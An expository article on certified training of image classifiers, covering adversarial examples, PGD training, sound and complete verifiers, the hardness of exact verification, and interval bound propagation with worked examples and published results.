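# Certified training of image classifiers with interval and linear bounds, and its use for continual learning

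## Adversarial perturbations and the worst-case training problem

Certified training is a group of methods that train neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a program can later prove that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. These proofs matter because of adversarial examples, which are images that a network gets wrong even though they differ imperceptibly from images it classifies correctly. At each training step, certified training computes a guaranteed limit on how badly the network can do under any small change to an image, and adjusts the weights to improve that limit.

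The same computations have since been used in continual learning, where one network learns a series of tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones. As Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues point out in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), the usual remedies, such as penalising changes to important weights or replaying old examples, reduce forgetting but offer no guarantee. Anyone who needs assurance therefore has to test the model again after each update. A method that bounds a network's output while the pixels vary can also bound it while the weights vary, and the software behind *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) already handled both cases. The image problem came first, and work on the weight problem uses the same terms.

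### Classifier, margin and perturbation ball

A classifier of the kind at issue here receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives 3,072 of them. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and passes every resulting number through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

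x₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x₂ = ReLU(W₂x₁ + b₂), …, f(x) = Wₙxₙ₋₁ + bₙ

Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the image, also fit this description, because a convolution is a linear map whose matrix has many zeros and repeated entries. The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one score, or logit, per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

For an image x whose correct class is y, the margin against another class i is the difference between the two scores:

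mᵢ(x) = f_y(x) − fᵢ(x)

With ten classes there are nine margins, and the prediction is right when all nine are positive.

The perturbation ball of radius ε around an image x, written B_ε(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε}, is the set of all images that differ from x by at most ε in every pixel value. This ball is a cube because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest single change, so all the values can change by up to ε at once. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide these by 255 and measure ε on the resulting scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 2/255 therefore allows every value to go up or down by up to two steps, and 8/255 allows up to eight.

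Changes this small matter because they add up. Suppose the margin were a linear function of the 3,072 values, with weights of average absolute value 0.01. Moving every value by 2/255 in the harmful direction would lower the margin by 3,072 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.24. Moving every value by 8/255 would lower it by about 0.96. For a linear function, this calculation gives the exact worst case. With ReLUs in between, it no longer works, because the harmful direction for one pixel can depend on where the others have moved. Trying every image is also infeasible. At a radius of 2/255, each value has five possible settings (fewer near black or white), so there are up to 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than two thousand digits.

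### The min-max problem

Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the network is on an image. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scores only through the margins:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), summed over all wrong classes i

Large positive margins bring the loss close to zero, and every margin that shrinks raises it. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, asked for weights that make it small on the worst image in each ball:

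min over θ of E [ max over x′ in B_ε(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ is all the weights and E is the average over images x with their labels y. The idea of minimizing the worst-case loss is much older than neural networks (it has been traced to Abraham Wald's work in statistics), but it gave a young field a definite target. If the inner maximum, which is the worst-case loss on an image, is below log 2 (about 0.69), no permitted change to that image can make the network misclassify it. This is because a margin of zero or less contributes at least 1 to the sum, which makes the loss at least log 2.

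The inner maximum is hard to compute because the loss, as a function of the pixels, has many separate peaks. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on verification for the result that deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is safe over a ball is NP-complete. All known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Training would require computing the maximum for every image at every pass through the data, so in practice people replace it with an approximation, from below or above, that takes less computation.

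From below, an attack searches the ball for a damaging image. Whatever it comes up with is a real member of the ball, so the loss there, the adversarial loss, cannot exceed the true maximum. From above, a bounding method computes for each margin a number that the margin never falls below anywhere in the ball. Since the loss rises as margins fall, putting these lower limits into the formula gives a value at least as high as the true maximum. This is the certified loss. Written out:

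adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss

If an attack on an image reaches a loss of 0.3 and the certified bound is 1.1, the true maximum could be above or below 0.69. Training that lowers the certified loss also forces down the worst-case loss, which can never be higher, whereas lowering the adversarial loss gives no such guarantee because another image in the ball may have a higher loss. However, the certified bound may be far too pessimistic, and the network then loses accuracy by guarding against images that do not exist. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) still describe the subject in terms of these lower and upper bounds in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, and the strongest current methods use both.

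### Adversarial training and what it leaves open

Adversarial training works from below. Mądry and colleagues' version uses an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which goes as follows.

1. Pick a random starting image inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign gives, for each value, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
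4. Pull back to the edge of the ball any value that has left it, and return to step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the pulling back, one round is

x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L))

After a set number of rounds, the training program uses the final image in place of the original training example and updates the weights as usual. For example, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains networks with ten rounds and a step size of ε/4. The extra rounds slow training. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) reports that, on a small network for handwritten digits, each pass through the data took 8.5 seconds with seven rounds of PGD and 1.5 seconds with standard training.

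The method was a large step forward in 2017. Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs against the strongest attacks they tried. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do significantly better, though they conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

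If PGD fails to find an adversarial image, that does not prove that none exists. Gowal and colleagues show this with a handwritten eight and a small network that seems robust at a radius of 0.1. PGD with 200 rounds and ten random restarts fails to change the prediction, but exhaustive search finds an image in the same ball that the network labels a two. This single example gives little indication of how often PGD misses such images.

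Weaker attacks are even less reliable tests of robustness. The fast gradient sign method, a single-step relative of PGD, moves directly to a corner of the ball, and training on it takes little compute. De Palma and colleagues describe a known failure of this method, called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists the single-step attack but its accuracy under PGD drops to about zero. Testing only with the attack used in training would not reveal the problem. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) note in *CTBENCH* that many early published defences similarly failed against attacks adapted to them.

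A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed one shows only that a particular search, with a particular budget, found no adversarial example. De Palma and colleagues grant that testing against a strong set of attacks is good enough for many practical purposes, but it leaves a safety-critical system exposed to attacks nobody has tried.

### Test beds

Nearly all the results in this field come from four collections of images.

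| Dataset | Images | Classes | Usual radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs, 32 × 32 | 10 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | colour photographs, 64 × 64 | 200 | 1/255 |
| ImageNet64 | ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 | 1,000 | 1/255 |

The MNIST radii are far larger than the others. A radius of 0.3 lets a pixel value change by up to 76 of the 255 steps. This is plainly visible, but the digits remain legible because they are almost purely black and white. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet64, which are harder datasets, the radii allow a change of a single step per pixel value. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, and ImageNet64 has about 1.28 million training and 50,000 test images. These images are small by the standards of computer vision.

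The usual network, CNN-7, is also small. It has seven layers, with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, found that it trains better with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a stable mean and spread. Later work has kept batch normalisation, placing it after every layer except the last. For comparison, the largest network Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 also had seven layers, five of them convolutional, with about 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters.

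The published results are easier to compare because they use the same architecture, but they are probably somewhat inflated. De Palma notes that he tuned his training settings directly on the evaluation images, as earlier work in the field had done.

### Three accuracies

Papers on certified training report three percentages for each network.

- Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly.
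- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated set of attacks.
- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier, a program that looks for proofs, has shown that no image in the perturbation ball changes the answer.

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It is usually infeasible to compute, but it lies between the certified and empirical accuracies. Stronger attacks lower the empirical figure, and better verifiers or longer time limits raise the certified one, so both figures depend on the evaluation method as well as the network.

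Mao and colleagues measured all three for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10. The table compares PGD training with interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest way to train on a certified loss. Standard training, with no defence, reaches 91.27% natural accuracy on the same dataset.

| Radius | Training | Natural | Empirical robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
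| 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |

For the IBP network at 2/255, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are so close that the true robust accuracy is known to within about a tenth of a percentage point. For the PGD network, it could be almost anything up to 72.41%. However, the IBP network's natural accuracy is lower than the PGD network's, by 21 points at 2/255 and 30 points at 8/255. At 8/255 the two networks are about equally accurate under attack, so the IBP network loses accuracy only on unperturbed images. Newer methods lose less natural accuracy, especially at 2/255.

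Mao and colleagues' zeros for the PGD networks come from trying to certify only the first ten test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Running out of time does not show that a network is vulnerable, and ten images are a small sample. De Palma later ran a similar test on the first 500 images with his own adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 he certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255, which supports the earlier zeros. On TinyImageNet, where Mao and colleagues had also recorded about zero, he certified 17.4%.

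## What a robustness certificate guarantees

Each image that counts towards certified accuracy has a certificate of its own, which is a proof about one network, one image and one radius. With the weights θ, the image x, its correct class y and the radius ε all fixed, the proved statement is:

for every x′ in B_ε(x) and every class i ≠ y: mᵢ(x′) > 0

To prove it, a verifier needs only a positive lower limit for each margin, not the exact minimum.

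The proof holds only for a particular network and input, up to a given radius. One more training step produces a different network, and the old certificate no longer applies. A second photograph of the same cat needs its own proof. A certificate at radius 2/255 also covers 1/255, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one, but it gives no guarantee at 3/255.

Researchers call this property local robustness. Global robustness covers a whole region of possible images instead of one small ball, and it is much harder to prove. The verifier in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) could handle networks with several hundred neurons for local robustness but only a few dozen for global robustness. Local robustness is easier to prove because many ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout a small ball, so the verifier has fewer cases to check.

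### Sound and complete verifiers

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) let a verifier return "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to get without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but not complete. Szász and colleagues point out that an attack such as PGD becomes a complete verifier if it returns "true" whenever it fails to find an adversarial image, because it cannot find one that does not exist. But this verifier is not sound, since it would have certified the handwritten eight that Gowal and colleagues' exhaustive search turned into a two.

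Only a sound verifier can issue certificates. A sound verifier that can also settle every case, given enough time, is usually called complete. An incomplete verifier quickly computes a lower bound on each margin and returns "unknown" when a bound is not positive. For example, if a margin never falls below 0.4 but its computed bound is −0.2, the verifier cannot show that the network is robust, even though it may well be. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses verification to find which pixels a prediction depends on. It relies on linear bounds despite this limitation because exact methods become intractable on realistic networks.

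### Why exact verification is hard

The standard hardness result comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which also introduced a complete verifier of that name. The result concerns the search for a counterexample, which means deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's input and output. For robustness, the input constraints describe the ball and the output constraint requires some margin to be zero or negative.

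The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. A network can compute the parts of a formula as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

- "Not a" is 1 − a.
- "a or b or c" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
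- "And" is the sum of the clause outputs. With n clauses, the sum reaches n only if every clause is true.

The network's output can therefore reach n if and only if the formula has a solution. A program that always answered such questions quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

One step of the proof needed repair. Network inputs can be any real number, so the construction must rule out values between 0 and 1, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the original device for this lets intermediate values through. They replaced it with the requirement

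ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0

which holds only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also fixed the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is no harder than NP. If someone states for every ReLU whether it is on or off, the network becomes a linear function, and a computer can check for a counterexample in polynomial time by linear programming. The difficulty thus comes from the on/off patterns. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ of them, and Sälzer and Lange show that the problem becomes polynomial once the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

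Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is finding a counterexample. Certification is the complementary problem, because a certificate covers every image in the ball, and Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, places it in co-NP. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, whereas a proof of robustness may have to account for a huge number of patterns. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that certification is co-NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

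These results describe the worst case, and a particular network can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that after their program split about 10% of the ReLUs into "on" and "off" cases, it could often fix all the others as on or off. Modern complete verifiers organise such splitting as branch and bound.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

In practice every verifier has a time limit, so even a complete one can end without an answer. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. One property limited the score of the "clear of conflict" advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours total and timed out on the other four. A second property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated option in similar conditions. Reluplex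 found counterexamples on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so people still have to judge whether a refuted property matters.

Image classifiers can have far more undecided cases. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network for which De Palma could certify only 1.2% of images at 2/255 served as a teacher. He trained a second network, the student, for certification while also making it imitate the teacher. Under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, the teacher reached 73.26% accuracy and the student 70.71%. With the same limit of 600 seconds per image, his verifier certified 64.4% of images for the student. Combining these figures with the natural accuracies (88.23% and 81.55%) gives a rough breakdown:

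| Outcome at 2/255 | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any perturbation | 11.8% | 18.5% |
| Refuted by an attack | 15.0% | 10.8% |
| Proved robust | 1.2% | 64.4% |
| Undecided | about 72% | about 6% |

The last row is approximate because the certified figures come from the first 500 test images and the others from the whole test set.

The undecided images may still be robust, so the teacher could be the more robust network. Its true robust accuracy could be as high as 73.26%, while the student's is at most 70.71%. The student's advantage is that its owner can prove most of its robustness. Whether that justifies losing nearly seven points of natural accuracy depends on how much the owner needs the proof.

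### Certificates that are valid but unhelpful

A network that gives the same answer for every image is perfectly robust, because no perturbation can change its prediction. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) uses such a classifier to show that a certificate need not carry useful information. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct predictions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, a constant classifier would score 10% for both natural and certified accuracy.

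A verifier can also prove that a wrong prediction is stable. If a network classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog, it may do so for every image in the ball. Wurm distinguishes between predicting a specified class throughout the ball and predicting any single class throughout it. Certified accuracy uses the first property, with the test image's label as the specified class. Without a label, only the second property can be used.

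A certificate can also guarantee errors. If the ball contains images that really belong to another class, the network must still give them the original label. The definition assumes that the true class is the same throughout the ball, which is plausible at a radius of 2/255 but cannot hold at every radius. If two images with different labels are at most 2ε apart in every pixel value, the image halfway between them lies in both balls. The network can give that image only one label, so at most one of the two original images can have a certificate for its correct class. At a radius of 0.5, this happens to every pair of images with different labels, because a uniformly grey image lies within 0.5 of every possible image. The MNIST radius of 0.3 avoids the conflict because the digits are nearly pure black and white, so two different digits usually differ by almost 1 in at least one pixel.

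### From test images to a new image

Each certificate is a mathematical proof, but certified accuracy is the percentage of images in a sample that have such a proof, so it depends on the sample. On CIFAR-10, De Palma's student network had a certified accuracy of 64.4% on the first 500 test images, and networks trained the same way averaged 64.43% on the full test set. The corresponding figures were 32.6% and 27.61% on TinyImageNet, and 5.6% and 14.12% on ImageNet64. The ImageNet64 gap is more than five times the standard error of a random sample of 500, so the first 500 images do not represent the whole set.

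Certified accuracy on a randomly drawn test set estimates the chance that a new image from the same source will be both correctly classified and provably robust. For a figure near 64%, the margin of error is about four percentage points with 500 test images and one point with 10,000. The estimate does not apply if an attacker can choose the starting image, because the attacker will pick one where the network is weak.

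A user can run the verifier on a new image without knowing its label. The verifier checks whether the network's prediction, say "cat", holds throughout the ball around the image. Suppose it does, and an attacker made the image by changing each pixel value of a clean photograph by at most ε. Because distance is symmetric, the clean photograph lies in that ball, so the network would have called it a cat too. The attack therefore did not change the prediction. The network may still be wrong about the clean photograph, and the user can only estimate how often that happens from labelled examples.

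### Changes outside the ball

Many ordinary changes to an image exceed the usual radii, so the certificate does not cover them, even though a person would hardly notice some of them. Brightening a picture by 5% of the scale raises every value by almost 13/255, which is more than the larger CIFAR-10 radius. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel turns some black pixels white, changing their values by up to 1, while the MNIST radius is 0.3. Small rotations have the same effect along edges.

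Cullen and colleagues also point out that a certificate's guarantee depends on how distance is measured. An ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 covers an image in which all 3,072 values have changed by 2/255, but not one in which a single value has changed by 3/255. An attacker who instead limits the number of changed pixels, or the total change, can use images that the certificate doesn't cover.

The same kind of guarantee can be given for other sets of images. In *OccRob* (2023), the verifier has to show that the prediction stays the same wherever a rectangle of a given size and colouring covers part of the image. The set has to be defined beforehand, which is hard for distribution shift, where images from a new camera, hospital or season differ from the training data. A verifier can check the ball around each new image, but the accuracy measured on the old test set may not hold for the new images.

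### Does certification make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues build a broader argument on these limits, starting with the claim that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different prediction, which need not be the nearest adversarial example. Calling that image an adversarial example assumes that the original prediction was right. The claim follows from the definition. Papers that report certified accuracy on labelled test images already meet the assumption, but a deployed system does not.

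Cullen and colleagues infer from this that a certificate cannot distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones, because both can be certified. That is also true, but an owner may not need to tell them apart. If the attacker can change each input value by at most ε, a certificate at ε shows that the attack did not change the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept this but object that the prediction may still be wrong, so their objection concerns the network's accuracy and the assumption about the attacker.

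They also suggest that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a practitioner can act on, but this does not hold for verifiers that are incomplete or run out of time. De Palma's teacher gets no certificate on nearly 99% of images, including many that withstand AutoAttack, so a missing certificate gives almost no information about any particular image.

Attackers need not stay inside the certified set, and certified radii are often too small to cover even all imperceptible changes. Nobody has a general solution. Researchers can certify larger balls or other kinds of change, but each new set has its own drawbacks, and no list of sets could include every possible change.

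Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. A sound certificate creates no new adversarial images, but it saves the attacker time by ruling out a region that contains none. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. That would help against an outsider, but someone who has the weights can run the verifier too.

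The last premise is that users who hear "certified" and "guarantee" may expect general protection and neglect other safeguards, which Cullen and colleagues call security theatre. They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and answer that false confidence is likely enough to cancel the benefit. This is an empirical claim, but they support it mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a method for limiting what published statistics reveal about individuals, whose formal guarantees vendors can use as advertising. The risk is plausible, but its size is unknown. Stating the network, the set of changes and the test data with every certified figure would reduce the risk.

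The title is therefore right that certified robustness does not by itself make a model secure, but the argument does not show that certificates are worthless against the attacks they cover.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

A certificate usually describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas computers round after almost every operation. Rounding can affect the verifier, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee soundness because they used floating-point arithmetic. Rounding also affects the deployed network, whose results can depend on the order of operations. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order of such sums from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the operations. All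 the verifiers they tested failed to bound the behaviour of these networks once deployed.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the risk for a different kind of certifier, which bounds how fast the network's output can change and measures perturbations by straight-line (ℓ2) distance. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, he attacked certified test images and found no false certificates.

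Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling this in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the change has almost no effect, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the large numbers erases small differences that decide the class. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. The same manipulation on CIFAR-10 produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

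Murray also built a certifier that adds a proven allowance for rounding and takes only milliseconds per image. It loses few certificates on most of his models, but more on CIFAR-10. His results suggest that rounding is a minor concern when people certify networks they trained themselves. It is a greater concern for a network from an untrusted source, because the supplier may have chosen weights that make a proof in exact arithmetic fail once rounding is taken into account.

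## Interval bound propagation and how networks are trained on it

The lower limits that certify an image's margins can be rough, but they must be quick to compute during training, because every image needs new ones each time the weights change. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with a lower and an upper limit on each pixel, then computes the limits on each layer's neurons from those of the layer before. Gowal and colleagues trace the underlying interval arithmetic to a 1958 paper by Teruo Sunaga.

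### Bounds for one layer

At the input, each pixel value lies within ε of its original value. It is convenient to describe such a range by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. Suppose a layer computes z = Wv + b, and each input vⱼ lies within rⱼ of μⱼ. Writing v = μ + d, with |dⱼ| ≤ rⱼ, output i becomes

zᵢ = (Wμ + b)ᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼdⱼ

The sum is largest when every dⱼ has size rⱼ and the same sign as Wᵢⱼ, and smallest when every sign is reversed. It therefore ranges from −Σⱼ|Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ to +Σⱼ|Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, which gives the rule for a linear layer:

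new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r

Here |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The linear margin with 3,072 weights, which a change of 2/255 per pixel value lowered by about 0.24, is a case of this rule with a single output. The rule uses two matrix multiplications instead of the usual one, so the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

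For the activation that follows, it is easier to work with the lower limit l = μ − r and the upper limit u = μ + r. ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so its smallest output occurs at l and its largest at u:

new lower limit = ReLU(l), new upper limit = ReLU(u)

The same rule works for any other increasing activation, such as the sigmoid. A ReLU whose input limits are both positive passes them on unchanged. If both are negative, the output is zero. A ReLU is unstable if its lower limit is negative and its upper limit is positive. In that case the lower limit becomes 0 and the upper limit stays the same, so limits of −1 and 3 become 0 and 3.

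Each rule is sound, meaning that if the intervals contain every value the neurons can take before a layer, the new intervals contain every value they can take after it. Applying the rules layer by layer therefore gives bounds on the class scores that hold for every image in the perturbation ball.

### Merging the last layer with the margin

A simple way to bound the margin f_y − fᵢ is to take the lower limit of the correct class's score and subtract the upper limit of the other score. This wastes precision, because both scores depend on the same hidden neurons. Let w_y and wᵢ be the rows of the last weight matrix for the two classes, and let μ and r describe the last hidden layer. If m⁰ is the margin computed at the centre μ, the simple method gives

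m⁰ − (|w_y| + |wᵢ|) · r

The margin is itself a linear function of the hidden neurons, with weights w_y − wᵢ. Applying the linear rule directly to this function gives

m⁰ − |w_y − wᵢ| · r

The second limit is never lower than the first, because |a − b| ≤ |a| + |b|. It is higher whenever a neuron with an uncertain value moves both scores in the same direction. For example, if a hidden neuron has radius 1 and feeds into the two scores with weights 3 and 2.5, the simple method subtracts 5.5, whereas the merged one subtracts 0.5.

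When Gowal and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, merging the last layer reduced the share of test images without a certificate by 3.88 percentage points, from about 30%. The gain was smaller for larger networks, which adapted better to the rougher bounds during training.

### A robust point that IBP cannot certify

Merging removes the waste only in the last layer. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows what remains. Its margin is

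m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.25

At the point (1, 1) the margin is 2 − 0 − 0.25 = 1.75. With ε = 0.5, both inputs range from 0.5 to 1.5, so each has centre 1 and radius 0.5. IBP then proceeds as follows.

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 2 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it lies between 1 and 3.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0 and also radius 1, because the rule uses absolute weights. It lies between −1 and 1.
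3. The first ReLU leaves its interval unchanged. The second is unstable, and its output lies between 0 and 1.
4. The lower limit of the margin is 1 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.25, and the upper limit is 3 − 0 − 0.25 = 2.75.

The lower limit is negative, so IBP returns "unknown".

We can find the true minimum by hand. The sum is always positive here, so the first ReLU has no effect. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second ReLU outputs zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.25, which is at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.25 = 2x₂ − 0.25, which is at least 0.75. The network is therefore robust at this point, although IBP cannot prove it.

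| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Margin | −0.25 to 2.75 | 0.75 to 2.75 |

Every interval before the last row is exact. The error arises because IBP keeps a separate range for each neuron and ignores that both neurons depend on the same inputs. A margin of −0.25 would require the sum and the difference to both equal 1, which happens only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and x₂ = 0 is outside the permitted range. The pairs of sums and differences that can occur form a diamond with half the area of the square that IBP considers.

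For any radius ε up to 1, the same steps give an IBP lower bound of 1.75 − 4ε and a true minimum of 1.75 − 2ε, so the gap between them grows with the radius. The network is robust at every radius below 0.875, but IBP can certify it only below 0.4375. In a deep network, each layer can widen the gap. Linear bounds reduce it by expressing each neuron in terms of the shared inputs, but they take more computation.

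### The certified loss

Let m̲ᵢ be the IBP lower limit of the margin against class i. The certified loss is then

L_cert = log(1 + Σ exp(−m̲ᵢ)), summed over all wrong classes i

The proof that it is an upper bound on the worst-case loss takes two lines:

1. For every image x′ in the ball and every wrong class i, mᵢ(x′) ≥ m̲ᵢ, so exp(−mᵢ(x′)) ≤ exp(−m̲ᵢ).
2. Summing over i and taking the logarithm, which is an increasing function, gives L(x′) ≤ L_cert for every x′, including the worst one.

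If the two-neuron network is a two-class classifier, its loss at (1, 1) is log(1 + exp(−1.75)), or about 0.16. The worst-case loss in the ball is about 0.39, and the certified loss is about 0.83. Since 0.83 is above log 2 (about 0.69), training would continue to change the weights even though no input in the ball is misclassified.

With more than two classes, the certified loss can exceed the worst-case loss even if every m̲ᵢ is the exact minimum of its margin. The cat's margin over "dog" may be smallest for one image and its margin over "deer" smallest for another, but the formula combines both minima as if they came from a single image. An image can also be certified when its certified loss is above log 2. For example, nine lower limits of 1 certify all nine margins but give a loss of about 1.46.

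The bounds are computed with matrix products, absolute values and ReLUs, so the certified loss can be differentiated with respect to the weights and reduced by ordinary gradient descent. The term |W|r penalises large weights wherever the incoming intervals are wide. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their IBP networks were extremely sparse compared with those of normally trained networks. They took this as a sign that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent, so they recommended larger networks.

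### The first IBP training methods

Two groups brought interval bounds into neural network training in 2018. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, 2018) used abstract interpretation, which proves facts about a computer program by running it on sets of values instead of single values. They defined several ways to pass a set through a network, some faster and others more precise, and trained networks on the results. Their method became known as DiffAI. The more precise options include zonotopes, sets that keep some of the dependence between neurons that plain intervals discard.

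Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind used only plain intervals and concentrated on making the training work. Compared with DiffAI, they used a different loss, merged the last layer with the margin and introduced a training schedule. They published the work at a computer-vision conference in 2019 as *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*.

Their training loss is a weighted average of the natural loss, computed on the unperturbed image, and the certified loss:

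L = κ · L_nat + (1 − κ) · L_cert

During training, the weight κ starts at 1, so that the network first learns to classify ordinary images, and then falls steadily to 0.5 or 0, whichever gives the better final result. Meanwhile, the radius ε rises from 0 to its final value, which makes the problem harder gradually. At ε = 0, the intervals have no width and the certified loss equals the natural loss. On CIFAR-10, training took 100,000 steps, with ε staying at 0 for the first 5,000 and rising over the next 50,000.

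The final training radius may be larger than the test radius. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues set it 10% higher. For MNIST, they trained the network at a radius of 0.4 and tested it at 0.3.

The gradual increase in ε was essential. Without it, no network in their MNIST test at a radius of 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the score for labelling every image a "one". Using cross-entropy helped less. It raised the small networks' certified accuracy by 4.42 points over a softplus loss, which penalises each margin separately. Merging the last layer as well brought the gain to 5.15 points.

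The results below are now dated, but they changed the field at the time. They have been converted from error rates to accuracies. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers in ten classes. The last column gives the certified accuracy that Gowal and colleagues listed as the best published for a single network.

| Dataset and radius | Natural | Under PGD | Certified | Earlier best certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
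| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% | 96.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.95% | 80.68% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 85.18% | 67.54% | 62.40% | 62.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.16% | 54.91% | 50.02% | 53.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% | 21.78% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% | none |

The table's last column makes the advance on CIFAR-10 at the standard radius of 8/255 look larger than it was, because an earlier method had already reached 26.67% at a slightly smaller radius, 7.65/255. IBP improved results most at large radii. At 2/255 it did worse than an earlier method that trained on linear bounds.

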